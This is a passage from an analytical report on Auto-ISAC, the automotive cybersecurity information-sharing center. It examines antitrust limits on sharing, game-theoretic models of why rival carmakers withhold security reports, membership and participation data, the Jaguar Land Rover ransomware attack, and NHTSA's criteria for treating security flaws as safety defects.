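An explicit promise not to exceed the guide would therefore be very risky in the United States. A court there would be more likely to judge an exchange of plans under the rule of reason. In Europe, the AdBlue decision makes even the exchange dangerous, because the engineers in that case also settled on a level of performance that met the legal requirement but did not exceed it.

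Auto-ISAC says its guides "do not limit technological innovation". The text itself does not, because it is not binding, but any limit would come from what members tell each other about their plans. MEMA's antitrust policy lists "avoiding product innovation" alongside limits on production. Auto-ISAC could add a similar line to its statement, with update periods and encryption as examples.

### No known case against an ISAC

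There appears to be no public record of a government or private plaintiff bringing an antitrust action against an ISAC, although the oldest of these centers have existed for more than 25 years. This is some evidence that the model is workable and that antitrust agencies do not consider it an enforcement priority.

It is weaker evidence that members always follow the rules. Agencies can close an investigation without announcing it, and companies can settle a complaint before anyone files a lawsuit. A plaintiff might also sue the members without naming the center. Most importantly, a car buyer or supplier harmed by something said in a closed working group would struggle to find out about it.

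Some carmakers' joint security work has extra legal protection. Under a 1993 law on cooperative research and production, companies can notify the government of a joint venture. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins can generally recover only actual losses, not triple that amount. The Automotive Cybersecurity Industry Consortium filed such a notice on 11 January 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2017). The consortium is a separate body, so its notice does not protect Auto-ISAC.

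## Why a company would help its rivals

If Auto-ISAC's safeguards work, an automaker can lawfully warn its competitors about a flaw, but it still needs a reason to. Companies have many reasons to join a security center, though most apply equally to a member that never reports anything.

### Joining and contributing

Besides alerts and early copies of the guides, members get a discount on a training course and tabletop exercises in which staff rehearse their response to an attack, according to a leaflet for prospective members (Auto-ISAC, 2024). The leaflet doesn't list submitting reports as a condition for any of these, although the unpublished member agreement may. When the center publicly asks for reports, it appeals to goodwill. On a community call in April 2024, for example, it urged its audience, "If you see something, say something!" (Auto-ISAC, 2024).

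Free-riding means using what others contribute while contributing little in return. A member can do this in good faith, as when a small supplier with two security engineers reads every alert for years and finds nothing of its own worth reporting. But if every member only read alerts, the center could distribute only what its own analysts and partners found.

### What the sender gains and risks

Early warning, the benefit that advocates of sharing usually mention first, helps the companies that receive the warning but not the sender, which already knows about the flaw. The sender gets early warnings itself only if other members send them, and they might do so whether or not it has contributed.

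The company that sends a report does benefit from help with analysis. An automaker that finds strange traffic in its logs may learn from the center's analysts or another member's engineers what the traffic is and how to stop it. In the invented example of the telematics unit, automaker D asked whether the temporary filter had worked for anyone, and the supplier that sent the report could also learn from the answers.

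Sharing a report can also help the company that sends it when its rivals use the same supplier. In Auto-ISAC's leaflet, Continental lawyer Michael King argues that a threat to one member will probably affect others because the industry's companies are so interconnected. If an automaker's report leads four other customers of the same supplier to ask for a repair, the supplier may finish it sooner.

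Protecting the industry's reputation is a weaker reason to share. Auto-ISAC's membership page says "an attack on one is an attack on all". That is true if buyers react to a hacked car by distrusting every connected car, but if they buy another brand instead, the attack helps the victim's rivals. Even when sharing protects the industry's reputation, a member that shares nothing benefits as much as the one that shared.

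Most of the work and risk falls on the company that sends a report. An engineer has to write it and a lawyer may have to check it. The company also runs some risk of a lawsuit, though the 2015 Act reduces that risk for information that qualifies. The report may also leak and embarrass the company. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two disputes over leaks from CERT, a US center that collects reports of software flaws. In January 2003 the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

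A company that shares a fix may also give up an advantage. An automaker that has repaired a flaw has a safer car than its rivals until it tells them how to do the same. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, note that a company may even hide a defense because it expects an attack on a competitor to bring it new customers.

A company can foresee these costs more easily than the benefits. David Turetsky and two colleagues from the University at Albany made this point on a January 2021 call run by Auto-ISAC. They also presented cases from fields such as finance, retail and aviation in which sharing had probably prevented or reduced harm. In one, a large retailer warned a few other retailers and then its ISAC about a threat, and others spotted the same threat. The cases show that sharing can work, but not how often it does,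 because the researchers were looking for successes.

### A game with two automakers

A simple game shows why these costs can stop companies from sharing even when all would gain. Automakers A and B each know about one flaw that also affects the other's cars. Each must decide whether to report it without knowing what the other will do. Reporting costs the sender 4 and is worth 6 to the rival. The units are arbitrary but could be millions of dollars.

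| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −4, B gets 6 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 6, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 6 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 4 by sharing and gets 0 by withholding. Whatever B does, A is better off by 4 if it withholds. B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and get nothing, although each would have had 2 if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

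This can happen even if neither company is hostile or shortsighted. A's manager may want the industry to share more and still see that A's own report only costs A money. A promise to share doesn't solve the problem, because each company would do better by breaking it.

### The same game, many times over

Carmakers deal with each other repeatedly. If A withholds information today, B can do the same next time, so A has to weigh a gain now against losses later. How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the present value of one unit received in the next round. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today.

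Suppose both companies share until one of them withholds, and then neither ever shares again. A company that keeps sharing receives 2 in every round, which is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A company that withholds information while the other still shares receives 6 once and nothing afterwards. Continued sharing is worth 2 / (1 − δ), which is at least 6 when δ is at least 4/6, or about 0.67. If δ is 0.5, sharing is worth 4 and the company does better by withholding, but if δ is 0.8, sharing is worth 10 and the company continues. In general, the threshold for δ is the cost of sharing divided by its value to the rival.

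Whether δ is above the threshold depends on how often the companies have something to report. If a company values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, annual rounds give a δ of 0.9, well above the threshold. If serious flaws turn up only once every four years, δ falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and cooperation narrowly fails. Companies see new attack indicators all the time, so reciprocity should work better for indicators than for rare and serious vulnerabilities.

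Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each company expects the other to withhold information forever, neither gains by being the only one to share, however patient it is. The companies also need some way to start trusting each other, which may be why Auto-ISAC's planners included "culture" on their list.

Naghizadeh and Liu extend the game to any number of companies. In their simplest version, each company gains a fixed amount from every other company that shares. With ten automakers and the same numbers as above, each gains 54 from the others and loses 4 by sharing its own information if all of them share. A company that withholds avoids that loss but risks losing the net gain of 50 in each later round, so the threshold falls to 4/54, or about 0.07.

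That figure is too optimistic for a real industry. It rests on the assumption that nine automakers would stop warning each other because a tenth had kept quiet, which would hurt them far more than it would help. Reports also overlap, so a tenth report on the same malware adds little. Naghizadeh and Liu allow for this in a second version, where each additional company that shares information adds less than the one before.

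### When the sender gets something back

Now suppose a company receives a private return of 5 whenever it sends a report, for example because the center's analysts find the cause of an intrusion that its own staff couldn't explain. The company then gains 5 from a report that costs it 4 to send.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

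Each company now does better by 1 if it shares, whatever its rival does. This holds even in a single round, so neither company needs to be patient or to punish the other. A smaller return also helps. With a return of 3, sharing brings a net loss of 1, and the threshold for δ falls from 4/6 to 1/6.

A benefit encourages companies to report only if they have to send a report to get it. Early copies of a guide make joining more attractive, but they don't encourage reporting if members that don't report get them too. A center that wants more reports should therefore fund quick, expert replies to companies that report before it funds another benefit for all members.

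### Anonymity and reciprocity

Auto-ISAC lets members submit reports anonymously, which removes much of the embarrassment. Suppose a company then loses 2 by sharing instead of 4. In a single round, it still does better by 2 if it withholds, so anonymity alone doesn't solve the problem. Anonymity should help in repeated play, because the minimum δ that sustains sharing falls from 4/6 to 2/6, but this assumes that each company can see when the other withholds.

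Anonymity can make a nervous company willing to report, but it also protects companies that never do. With only two companies, it would hide nothing, because each would know that any report it didn't send came from the other. But Auto-ISAC had 77 members in April 2024. If its reports carry no names, a member can't tell which of the other 76 have sent nothing, so it can't respond by withholding reports from them. It could stop sharing altogether, but that would also punish the members that contribute.

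Putting names on reports would solve only part of this, because a silent member may be hiding a flaw or may not have found one. Rivals sometimes find out later which is true, for instance when an outside researcher publishes a flaw and the automaker turns out to have known about it for a year. Naghizadeh and Liu assume in their model that such monitoring is imperfect. An observer has a small probability ε of wrongly suspecting an honest company and a probability α, greater than one half, of catching one that conceals.

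In theory, a central monitor can support cooperation between rivals. The monitor, which could be a government body or a research group, judges how complete each company's reports are and publishes its ratings. The ratings are sometimes wrong, but every company sees the same ones, so they can respond together. If the companies care enough about future payoffs, they can sustain nearly full sharing. In one two-company example, future payoffs stay the same if both appear honest. If only one appears to have concealed something, its future payoffs fall and the other company's rise, so the pair can punish a suspect without ending the exchange.

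A center would have to be careful with such ratings. Suppose 70 of its members share honestly and 7 conceal, and the monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest members (ε) and catches 60 percent of the concealers (α). It would flag 7 honest members and about 4 concealers, so most of the flagged members would be innocent. A private conversation would therefore be a more sensible response to a single bad rating than expulsion.

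Auto-ISAC's staff are well placed to do some of this, because the Intelligence Coordinator takes questions about a report back to the member that sent it. The center could keep names off its alerts and still track who contributes. It could privately tell each member how its contributions compare with the median, or give contributors faster help from its analysts. Auto-ISAC doesn't appear to have published any rule of this kind.

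If Auto-ISAC counted each member's reports, a member that needed credit could send a batch of outdated internet addresses, so the staff would have to judge whether reports are useful. Publishing a list of the companies that report the most flaws could make readers think those companies have the most flaws. The staff may also hesitate to tell a large automaker on the board that it isn't doing its share, because the members govern the organization they work for.

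Naghizadeh and Liu find that a group without a monitor can also support cooperation if companies tell each other who they believe is withholding information. Among carmakers, this would require a company to accuse a competitor, or perhaps a customer, on incomplete evidence.

### Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn: free-riding without any cost of sharing

In the two-automaker game, companies withhold because reporting costs them something. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, reach the same result without that cost. They model two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. A company's chance of a breach falls as its own spending rises, and also as it receives more of its rival's security work. Company A chooses its spending x_A to minimize its expected total cost:

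P(x_A, θ_B·x_B) · L + x_A

Here P is the probability of a breach, L is the loss if one happens, x_B is B's spending and θ_B is the portion of its security information that B shares, from 0 to 1.

The paper makes two important simplifications: a breach at one company neither helps nor harms the other, so A has no wish to see B hacked, and sharing neither helps nor harms the sender directly. The first simplification is deliberate, because the aim was to look for less obvious barriers to sharing.

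They first assume the center can force both companies to share. In the simplest version, each dollar B spends protects A as well as θ_B dollars of A's own spending, where θ_B is the fraction B shares. Suppose each company would spend 10 alone, and each must share half. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from the other, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

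In more general versions of the model, sharing can leave a company either more secure or less secure. In one example, a company that faces a loss of 100 cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when its rival shares information. Its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent, but its total expected cost still falls. This is worse for a car buyer than for the automaker, because the buyer bears part of the harm from a hacked car and doesn't receive the savings.

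In the model, enforced sharing always lowers the companies' total costs, but they still spend too little on security. Each ignores the benefit that its security work brings to the other, so a small increase in spending by either one would save the two companies more than it costs.

In the model, when each company can choose how much to share, neither shares anything in equilibrium. Suppose that, in the example above, A stops sharing while B continues. B no longer gets A's help, so it goes back to spending 10. Half of that reaches A, so A needs to spend only 5 instead of 6.7. A's sharing had let B spend less, which reduced the help A got from B. Once A stops, B gets nothing in return for sharing and has no reason to continue.

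The proposed remedy is for the center to charge A for B's actual losses from breaches and pay A a fixed subsidy equal to the losses B should expect if both companies behaved ideally. A would then lose money whenever its silence made a breach at B more likely. If both behave ideally, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average. But the center would have to verify every loss and know how each company's spending affects its risk. Ford seems unlikely to agree to cover Toyota's losses from an attack, and Toyota seems unlikely to open its books to prove them.

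### Gal-Or and Ghose: why close competitors might share more

Gal-Or and Ghose add customers to the problem. Their two companies sell similar but not identical products. Each first chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then sets its price. Company A's sales are

q_A = a_A − b₁·p_A + b₂·p_B + B_A

where p_A and p_B are the two prices and a_A is A's basic demand. The number b₂ measures how readily customers switch between the products. If it is zero, the companies don't compete at all, and if it equals b₁, the products are perfect substitutes.

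The last term, B_A, is the effect of security on A's sales. It rises with A's security investment and falls with B's, because B then looks safer by comparison. It also rises when B shares information, because customers trust A more if they know A can draw on B's experience. It falls if A's reports leak and frighten customers away.

In this model the companies share some information but never all of it, because the risk of leaks eventually outweighs the benefit. If one company shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. In the 2003 model, by contrast, a company free-rides by using its rival's help to spend less. The results differ mainly because security information in this model increases demand for the recipient's product as well as saving the recipient money.

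Gal-Or and Ghose's most surprising result is that sharing is worth more when companies' products are closer substitutes, provided that one company's security investment doesn't take too many customers from the other. When company A shares information with company B, customers value B's product more, so B can raise its price. A is then under less pressure to keep its own price low, which helps A most when customers can easily switch. Larger companies also share more, because they spread the benefit over more sales.

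In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing attracts companies partly because it raises prices. The US antitrust agencies assumed in 2014 that exchanging cyber threat information was unlikely to do so. These views conflict less than they seem to, because customers in the model pay more for a product they trust more, and society as a whole is better off with sharing than without. Gal-Or and Ghose still warn against letting the members of a sharing center agree on prices.

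They also compare three ways of deciding how much to share. Companies share the least when each decides separately. They would share more if a center set the amount to maximize its members' joint profits, and more still if the center also counted the benefit to customers. If one company commits before the other, both share more than if they had chosen at the same time. This suggests that a large automaker could start an exchange by contributing openly before it knows what the others will do.

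Two conditions can weaken or reverse the main result. If customers don't respond favorably to sharing, neither company shares anything. If A's information lowers B's costs on every unit it sells, B can cut its prices, so A has less reason to help. An automaker has per-unit costs like these if it pays a contractor a monthly fee for each connected car the contractor monitors. The model also assumes that whatever a company shares is true.

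### Later replies and tests

Naghizadeh and Liu point out that the 2003 model covers only one round. They agree that companies would share nothing in a single round, and that disclosure costs probably exceed any benefit from more trusting customers. To encourage sharing, they propose repeated rounds and monitoring instead of charges or subsidies.

Other economists have modeled the sharing of vulnerabilities, which is closer to Auto-ISAC's work. Khouzani, Pham and Cid (2014), in *Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments*, studied two competitors that decide how much to invest in finding flaws and how much to tell each other. According to *Shall we collaborate?* (2016), a review of such models, they worked out the conditions that encourage sharing. Davidson, Fenn and Cid (2016), in *A Model for Secure and Mutually Beneficial Software Vulnerability Sharing*,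 extended that model to look for exchanges that benefit both competitors. Some later models also include a body like Auto-ISAC. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey, describes games in which companies send what they choose to a third party, which combines the information and returns all of it to every company. A company that sends nothing receives as much as the others, so companies have an incentive to free-ride.

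Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies in which companies' market value fell after they announced a security breach. This supports the idea that disclosure is costly, but those announcements were public, and a confidential report to a center should cost much less. They also cite a study which found that identity theft fell after states required companies to disclose breaches. This is evidence that disclosure can help, but because it was mandatory, the study can't show whether companies would disclose voluntarily.

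Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey on whom companies notified after a security incident. About 48 percent of those who answered the question said they had notified no one, and fewer than 10 percent said they had notified an ISAC. These numbers fit the prediction that companies will withhold information, but many of the respondents may not have belonged to an ISAC, and most ISACs were only a few years old. Both the 2003 and the 2005 papers call for rigorous studies of how much ISAC members share.

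### Which assumptions fit carmakers

| Assumption | Used by | Fit with the car industry |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's security work can replace some of one's own | Gordon and colleagues | Good for parts from a shared supplier, poor for an automaker's own software |
| A breach at one company doesn't affect the other | Gordon and colleagues | Poor, since buyers may switch brands or distrust all connected cars |
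| Sending a report has no direct cost or benefit | Gordon and colleagues | Poor, because reports take staff time and may bring expert help |
| Customers reward companies for sharing | Gal-Or and Ghose | Weak for car buyers, better for suppliers' customers |
| The companies will keep dealing with each other | Naghizadeh and Liu | Good, since large automakers rarely leave the market |
| Someone can judge who is withholding | Naghizadeh and Liu | Poor for members, better for the center's staff |

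The customers' response matters most, because in Gal-Or and Ghose's model companies share nothing without it. Few people comparing a Toyota Camry with a Honda Accord are likely to know that both companies belong to Auto-ISAC. Even a buyer who looks it up can see only that they are members. The reports are confidential and often anonymous, so no buyer can reward Honda for sending more of them than Toyota. At best, the demand effect gives an automaker a reason to join, but not to share more.

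Suppliers are in a different position because their customers are automakers, which employ security experts and attend the same working groups. A Bosch engineer who explains a flaw well in front of thirty automakers may help Bosch win its next contract. Gal-Or and Ghose make a similar point about technology vendors that sell to large corporations. But automakers may remember the flaw longer than the explanation, and the supplier's report may also help competing suppliers, as it did in the telematics unit example.

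The type of information also changes which model fits. Sharing ransomware indicators has few drawbacks for the sender, and they come up often enough for reciprocity to work. Reporting an unrepaired flaw in an automaker's own software has far greater drawbacks, and the report may be useless to rivals that don't run that software. Reporting a flaw in a shared chip also has serious drawbacks, but the report is very useful to others, and the sender may get its own repair sooner if more customers press the chipmaker. If these models are roughly right, members should send indicators freely, report flaws in shared parts when they need help with them, and keep most flaws in their own software to themselves.

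## Who takes part and how much they contribute

Checking these predictions would require knowing how many reports each member sends and what kind they are. Auto-ISAC doesn't appear to publish that, though it publishes plenty about who belongs and who attends. There is less public evidence about attendance than about membership, less still about contributions, and least about their effects. A company is a member once Auto-ISAC has admitted it and it pays its dues. It attends if its staff join the calls, working groups and summits. It contributes if it sends information that other companies can use, and the contribution has an effect if another company avoids some harm because of it.

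### From 14 automakers to about 80 companies

| Date | Members | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 14 | All automakers |
| 2022 (Davis's slides) | 78 | 29 automakers, 49 others |
| 31 December 2022 | 76 | |
| 1 September 2023 | 76 | 30 automakers, 46 others; five more companies waiting to join |
| 31 December 2023 | 79 | |
| March 2024 | 77 | |
| April 2025 | 80 | |

The April 2025 total comes from a release by Shokouhi and appears to be the latest exact figure Auto-ISAC has published. Garmin and PlusAI joined in July 2025. Torc Robotics has also joined, according to AutoTechInsight's *Torc Robotics joins Auto-ISAC for autonomous truck cybersecurity collaboration*. Other companies may have left, so the current total is probably still near 80.

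Most of the growth since 2015 came from outside the founding group. The number of automakers roughly doubled by September 2023, while suppliers and commercial vehicle companies went from none to 46. The total has barely changed since 2022. Auto-ISAC's *Enhancing Automotive Cybersecurity* (2023) reports 10 percent membership growth for that year, but this seems to count only companies that joined. Compared with the roster in Auto-ISAC's *Driving a Secure Future* (2022), its roster has eight new companies and is missing five, a net gain of three, or 4 percent. One of the five, the parts maker Meritor, had only become an affiliate of another member, Cummins. The others included Argo AI, Canoo and TuSimple, all young companies working on driverless or electric vehicles.

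Press releases are a poor way to follow these changes. In March 2024 Auto-ISAC welcomed Amazon and the parts maker Phinia as new members and said it had 77 members in total, according to Telematics Wire's *Auto-ISAC welcomes Amazon & PHINIA as new members* (2024). But both companies were already on the December roster, which had 79 names.

### Dues, suppliers and their contracts

Members pay dues, but Auto-ISAC does not appear to publish the amounts. In 2022 its board approved a new membership tier for smaller companies, which suggests that the existing terms had deterred some of them. According to Auto-ISAC, security vendors and other strategic partners paid no fee as of September 2023, though they could contribute in kind. A grant from NHTSA also paid for the creation of the center's training program. An annual fee gives a company a reason to read alerts but no extra reason to send them.

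Suppliers could join from 2016. Panasonic, Sumitomo Electric and the telematics company Geotab were among those that joined in July 2017, according to FleetOwner's *Geotab, Panasonic and Sumitomo join Auto-ISAC* (2017). Their membership should have made the exchange more useful, because a supplier often knows about a flaw before its customers do and knows which of them bought the part.

Suppliers may also want to share a report but not be allowed to, a problem the economic models leave out. A supplier that develops a radio for one automaker may have promised to keep everything about it confidential. In the invented example of the telematics unit, the supplier might need permission from automakers A, B and C before it could warn anyone else, and any of them could refuse. According to Auto-ISAC, its legal working group wrote a "release document" in 2022 to help members share "earlier and more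 often" despite their existing contracts. The document is one of the few public signs of what holds reports back. It is not known how many companies have used it.

### What "99 percent of vehicles" measures

Auto-ISAC regularly states that its members represent more than 99 percent of the light-duty vehicles on North American roads. Because this figure counts vehicles, large automakers affect it far more than small ones, and parts suppliers do not affect it at all. It also includes old cars that have no wireless connection, so a 2005 Toyota Corolla counts as much as a new one.

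The 99 percent figure is sometimes misstated. A January 2025 release from Shokouhi, for example, applies it to manufacturers instead of vehicles. That claim is much stronger and almost certainly wrong, because the market has only a few dozen automakers, so a single absence would bring the share below 99 percent.

Auto-ISAC used the 99 percent figure in July 2018 and was still using it when it announced its 2026 summit. If North America has 300 million light vehicles, nonmembers could have made at most 3 million of them. Tesla, which was not a member in 2023, adds more cars every year, so the percentage presumably needs checking from time to time. Auto-ISAC does not appear to explain how it calculates the figure.

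Even if the 99 percent figure is exactly right, it doesn't measure how much members contribute. It is the members' share of cars on the road, so it would stay the same if they all stopped sending reports.

### Tesla and Jaguar Land Rover

Tesla and Jaguar Land Rover were missing from the rosters of September and December 2023. Jaguar Land Rover appears to have joined since then. By 24 April 2026, Auto-ISAC's home page showed an image labeled "JLR Logo" among what seem to be its members' logos. Auto-ISAC does not appear to have announced the company's membership in a press release, and neither the date nor the reason for joining is public.

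There is no comparable sign that Tesla has joined. In an undated update on product liability, the law firm Snell & Wilmer describes the members as all automakers operating in North America except Tesla. That was not true at the end of 2023, when Jaguar Land Rover was also missing, but the rosters do omit Tesla. The lack of a press release about Tesla joining proves little, because Jaguar Land Rover seems to have joined without one.

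Neither Tesla nor Auto-ISAC appears to have publicly explained Tesla's absence. One possible reason is that Tesla designs much of its own software and electronics, so it would learn less than other automakers from reports about shared parts. Another is that it can already get the daily bulletin and the best practice guides without joining. These are guesses, but the same reasons could also lead a company to join and contribute little, and nobody outside Auto-ISAC would notice.

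### Europe and Japan

Auto-ISAC registered a European office in Stuttgart in 2022. That October it signed an agreement with the European trade associations for automakers (ACEA) and suppliers (CLEPA) to create a central European hub for sharing information on vehicle security. Five of the 12 companies that joined Auto-ISAC that year were in Europe. A committee of European members sets the branch's goals, and its chair has a seat on the main board. In 2023 the branch hired its own vehicle security analyst and held its first summit, in Sochaux, France, which 128 people attended. By April 2026, Auto-ISAC had added Renault's logo to its home page. The branch is still active, with a members-only workshop on tracing where components come from scheduled for June 2026 at Ferrari's base in Maranello.

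Japan has a separate center, J-Auto-ISAC. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Auto-ISAC in October 2023, and the two planned joint training events and meetings where members of both could discuss emerging problems. Auto-ISAC wrote that the agreement "opened the way to begin coordinating" the sharing of sensitive information. There appears to be no public account of how many reports the two have since shared. Toyota, Honda and several other Japanese automakers were already members of Auto-ISAC, so some information could reach Japan through them, as far as the sharing labels allowed.

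### Who turns up

| Activity | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations for the annual US summit | 546 | 485 | 563 |
| Registrations for Partner Week, when vendors present their products | 206 | 253 | – |
| Average audience at a Partner Week session | 35 | 40 | – |
| Companies in the security chiefs' group | 27 | 31 | – |
| Sessions in which members or partners teach members | 7 | 9 | – |

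Registration figures overstate attendance. In 2023, 253 people registered for Partner Week, but the average session drew 40. The figures also include people from outside the member companies. The monthly community call, which was open to anyone, had an average audience of 250 that year. At the 2022 summit, 281 of the 546 registrants came from member companies.

Counting companies is more informative. The 31 companies in the security chiefs' group made up about 39 percent of the membership at the end of 2023. Employees of 53 companies, or 70 percent of the members, signed up for the pilot training courses in 2022, and 54 automakers and suppliers worked on the 2025 report about software components. Most members will evidently give staff time to a course or a joint document. Fewer send an executive to a monthly meeting where companies discuss attacks on themselves, though some smaller members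 may not have a security chief to send.

Attendance can lead to contribution, since people who know each other find it easier to call one another. But companies can also attend instead of contributing, and one that sends three engineers to every meeting without ever sharing anything still looks very active in these figures.

### Who sends reports

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 annual report gives the number of reports members submitted or the number of members that submitted any. Both suggest that the center's leaders wanted more sharing. In 2022 the information-sharing committee finished a "Commitment to Share", a pledge by members to share security information and threat intelligence. The board endorsed it, but a pledge alone will change little if the game theory is right.

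The next year the same committee reviewed the center's internal metrics on intelligence sharing and, according to Auto-ISAC, "developed recommendations for improving participation and tracking of Member activity". The recommendations are only weak evidence that participation was low, since a committee that reviews participation will nearly always recommend more of it. Auto-ISAC has apparently published neither the metrics nor the recommendations. The European members planned a study of information sharing for the same year, and its results don't appear to be public either.

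In 2024 Auto-ISAC gave its first award for information sharing to International, a truck maker formerly called Navistar. According to Shokouhi, International had sent indicators through the automated exchange, written intelligence reports and posted requests for information. This is the most specific public evidence about any one member's contributions, and it fits the prediction that companies share indicators readily. The announcement mentions no flaw in International's own trucks, but a press release would be unlikely to mention one even if the company had reported several. Only members who contribute can win the award, and this is the kind of reward that encourages sharing in the models.

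The total number of reports would be little help in judging how evenly members contribute. If 77 members sent 1,000 reports in a year, each might have sent about 13, or three might have sent 900 and the rest 100 combined. In the second case, the center would depend on three security teams and whoever sets their budgets.

The federal government's Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service run by CISA through which agencies and companies send each other indicators by computer, shows how serious that dependence can be. A 2024 audit by the Homeland Security inspector general found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sending them. The auditors could see the drop because they had counts for several years. An outsider who knew only that the service still had participants would have missed it. The comparison with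 Auto-ISAC is loose, because Auto-ISAC members share much more than automated indicators.

Surveys of members could fill part of the gap, but the published ones mostly measure satisfaction. In 2022, 83 percent found the content of the US summit valuable, and in 2023, 96 percent found the information at the European summit relevant. Auto-ISAC also surveys its members each year about their priorities. It would be more useful to ask companies whom they told after an incident, as was done in a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite. There seems to be no recent public equivalent for carmakers.

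### The Jaguar Land Rover attack and the problem of effect

The best evidence that sharing can prevent harm comes from case studies, such as those the University at Albany researchers presented on an Auto-ISAC community call (Auto-ISAC, 2021). We can be sure that the warning in their retail case made the difference only if we know that the other retailers would not have spotted the threat anyway and that the attackers would have succeeded. Comparing dates can sometimes establish the first point, but whether the attackers would have succeeded is nearly always a judgment.

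Auto-ISAC's stated goal is zero safety-related cybersecurity incidents, according to Francy and colleagues. Reaching that goal wouldn't show that the center works, because the number may already have been at or near zero before it opened. NHTSA's review after the Jeep demonstration, before the sharing platform existed, found no confirmed incidents of this kind.

Attacks on automakers' business networks are common enough to make a better test. One of the worst was a ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025. It stopped all of the company's production worldwide for more than three weeks, according to Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection and dates the attack to October. Could Auto-ISAC have prevented it?

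It is hard to judge whether Auto-ISAC membership helped Jaguar Land Rover, or would have helped it, partly because it is unclear whether the company was a member when it was attacked. It joined at some point between January 2024 and April 2026. If it was already a member, the answer depends on whether any company had reported the attackers' methods, whether the alert reached the right people, and what they did with it. If it was not, the same questions apply to the alert it would have received. The answers are in private records.

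Auto-ISAC members suffer attacks too, so we can't assume that Jaguar Land Rover was attacked because it stayed outside. Halcyon describes a global automaker that criminals reportedly compromised at least four times between 2024 and January 2026, directly or through subsidiaries. Halcyon doesn't name the automaker, but the details match incidents reported at Nissan, a member since at least 2022. None of these incidents is known to have stopped production as the Jaguar Land Rover attack did. That might be due to shared warnings, better defenses, luck, or criminals who wanted data more than a shutdown.

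Comparing many companies would be better than comparing two, but nearly every large automaker is a member. The few outsiders may also differ from members in other ways that affect their security. Long shutdowns are rare as well. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 30 automakers has a 3 percent chance of one in any year, and that good sharing would cut this to 2 percent. Over ten years, we would expect nine shutdowns without sharing and six with it. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three, so even a reduction by a third would be hard to detect after a decade.

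The attack's aftermath would be easier to study. If Jaguar Land Rover had sent Auto-ISAC the addresses and tools its attackers used, other members could have searched their own logs for them. If a member had then found the same intruders in its network before its own alarms went off, and removed them in time, that would be strong evidence that sharing prevented harm. The center could publish a yearly count of such cases without naming anyone. But members would have to report their near misses, and a company that has quietly removed an intruder has little to gain by telling anyone.

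## Private sharing and the duty to tell the regulator

Although a company can often keep quiet about an intruder it has removed from its own network, it may have to report a dangerous flaw in cars it has already sold, whether or not it belongs to Auto-ISAC.

In the invented example of the telematics unit, the supplier told its customers, then Auto-ISAC and finally the public. Nobody told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Whether someone should have told it depends on what an attacker could do to the car after taking over the modem.

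### Exchange, reporting and disclosure

In a voluntary exchange, companies tell each other about a flaw and choose what to say and who may read it. Under mandatory reporting, a company must tell an authority, usually by a deadline, and the authority may be able to order a repair or seek a penalty. Public disclosure lets owners protect themselves, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw.

Under US law, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must file a public report describing the defect and the events that led to the recall, as NHTSA explains. An automaker therefore can't report a safety defect in confidence, so reporting one is a more serious decision than posting an alert on Auto-ISAC's platform.

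### When a security flaw is a safety defect

A manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety, according to the U.S. Code (2015). A security flaw meets this test if it is a defect and creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident.

NHTSA often counts failures to decide whether an ordinary part is defective. That method doesn't suit a radio that works normally but also accepts an intruder's commands. In a September bulletin, NHTSA (2016) took the view that a defect exists once the root cause of a software hazard is known, even if nothing has failed. Nobody needs to have been hurt, either. Courts have found a risk unreasonable even when they expected very few injuries, because the hazard was as serious as an engine fire.

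In the draft of that bulletin, published in April, NHTSA (2016) had proposed five factors for judging whether a cybersecurity vulnerability poses an unreasonable risk:

- how long ago someone discovered it
- how much expertise an attacker would need
- whether knowledge of the underlying system is public or restricted
- how long an attacker would have to exploit it
- whether the attack requires specialized equipment

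Under the draft, NHTSA might require a recall if a flaw gave remote access to the brakes, steering or acceleration, even without a known attack. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to review cybersecurity further, so the final bulletin left the subject to later guidance, which NHTSA does not appear to have issued. The five factors show how NHTSA was thinking in 2016, but they are not settled policy.

In the telematics example, an attacker who can only read the car's location has invaded the driver's privacy without making a crash more likely. If the modem can send commands to the brakes, the flaw is probably a safety defect. It is harder to classify a flaw that lets an attacker stop the car from calling for help after a crash. It causes no accident, but it could make an injury worse, so it might still meet the legal definition. Flaws in key fobs often aren't safety defects. Simshauser, NHTSA's chief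 counsel, said they affect consumers, insurance and brands but may not pose a specific safety concern.

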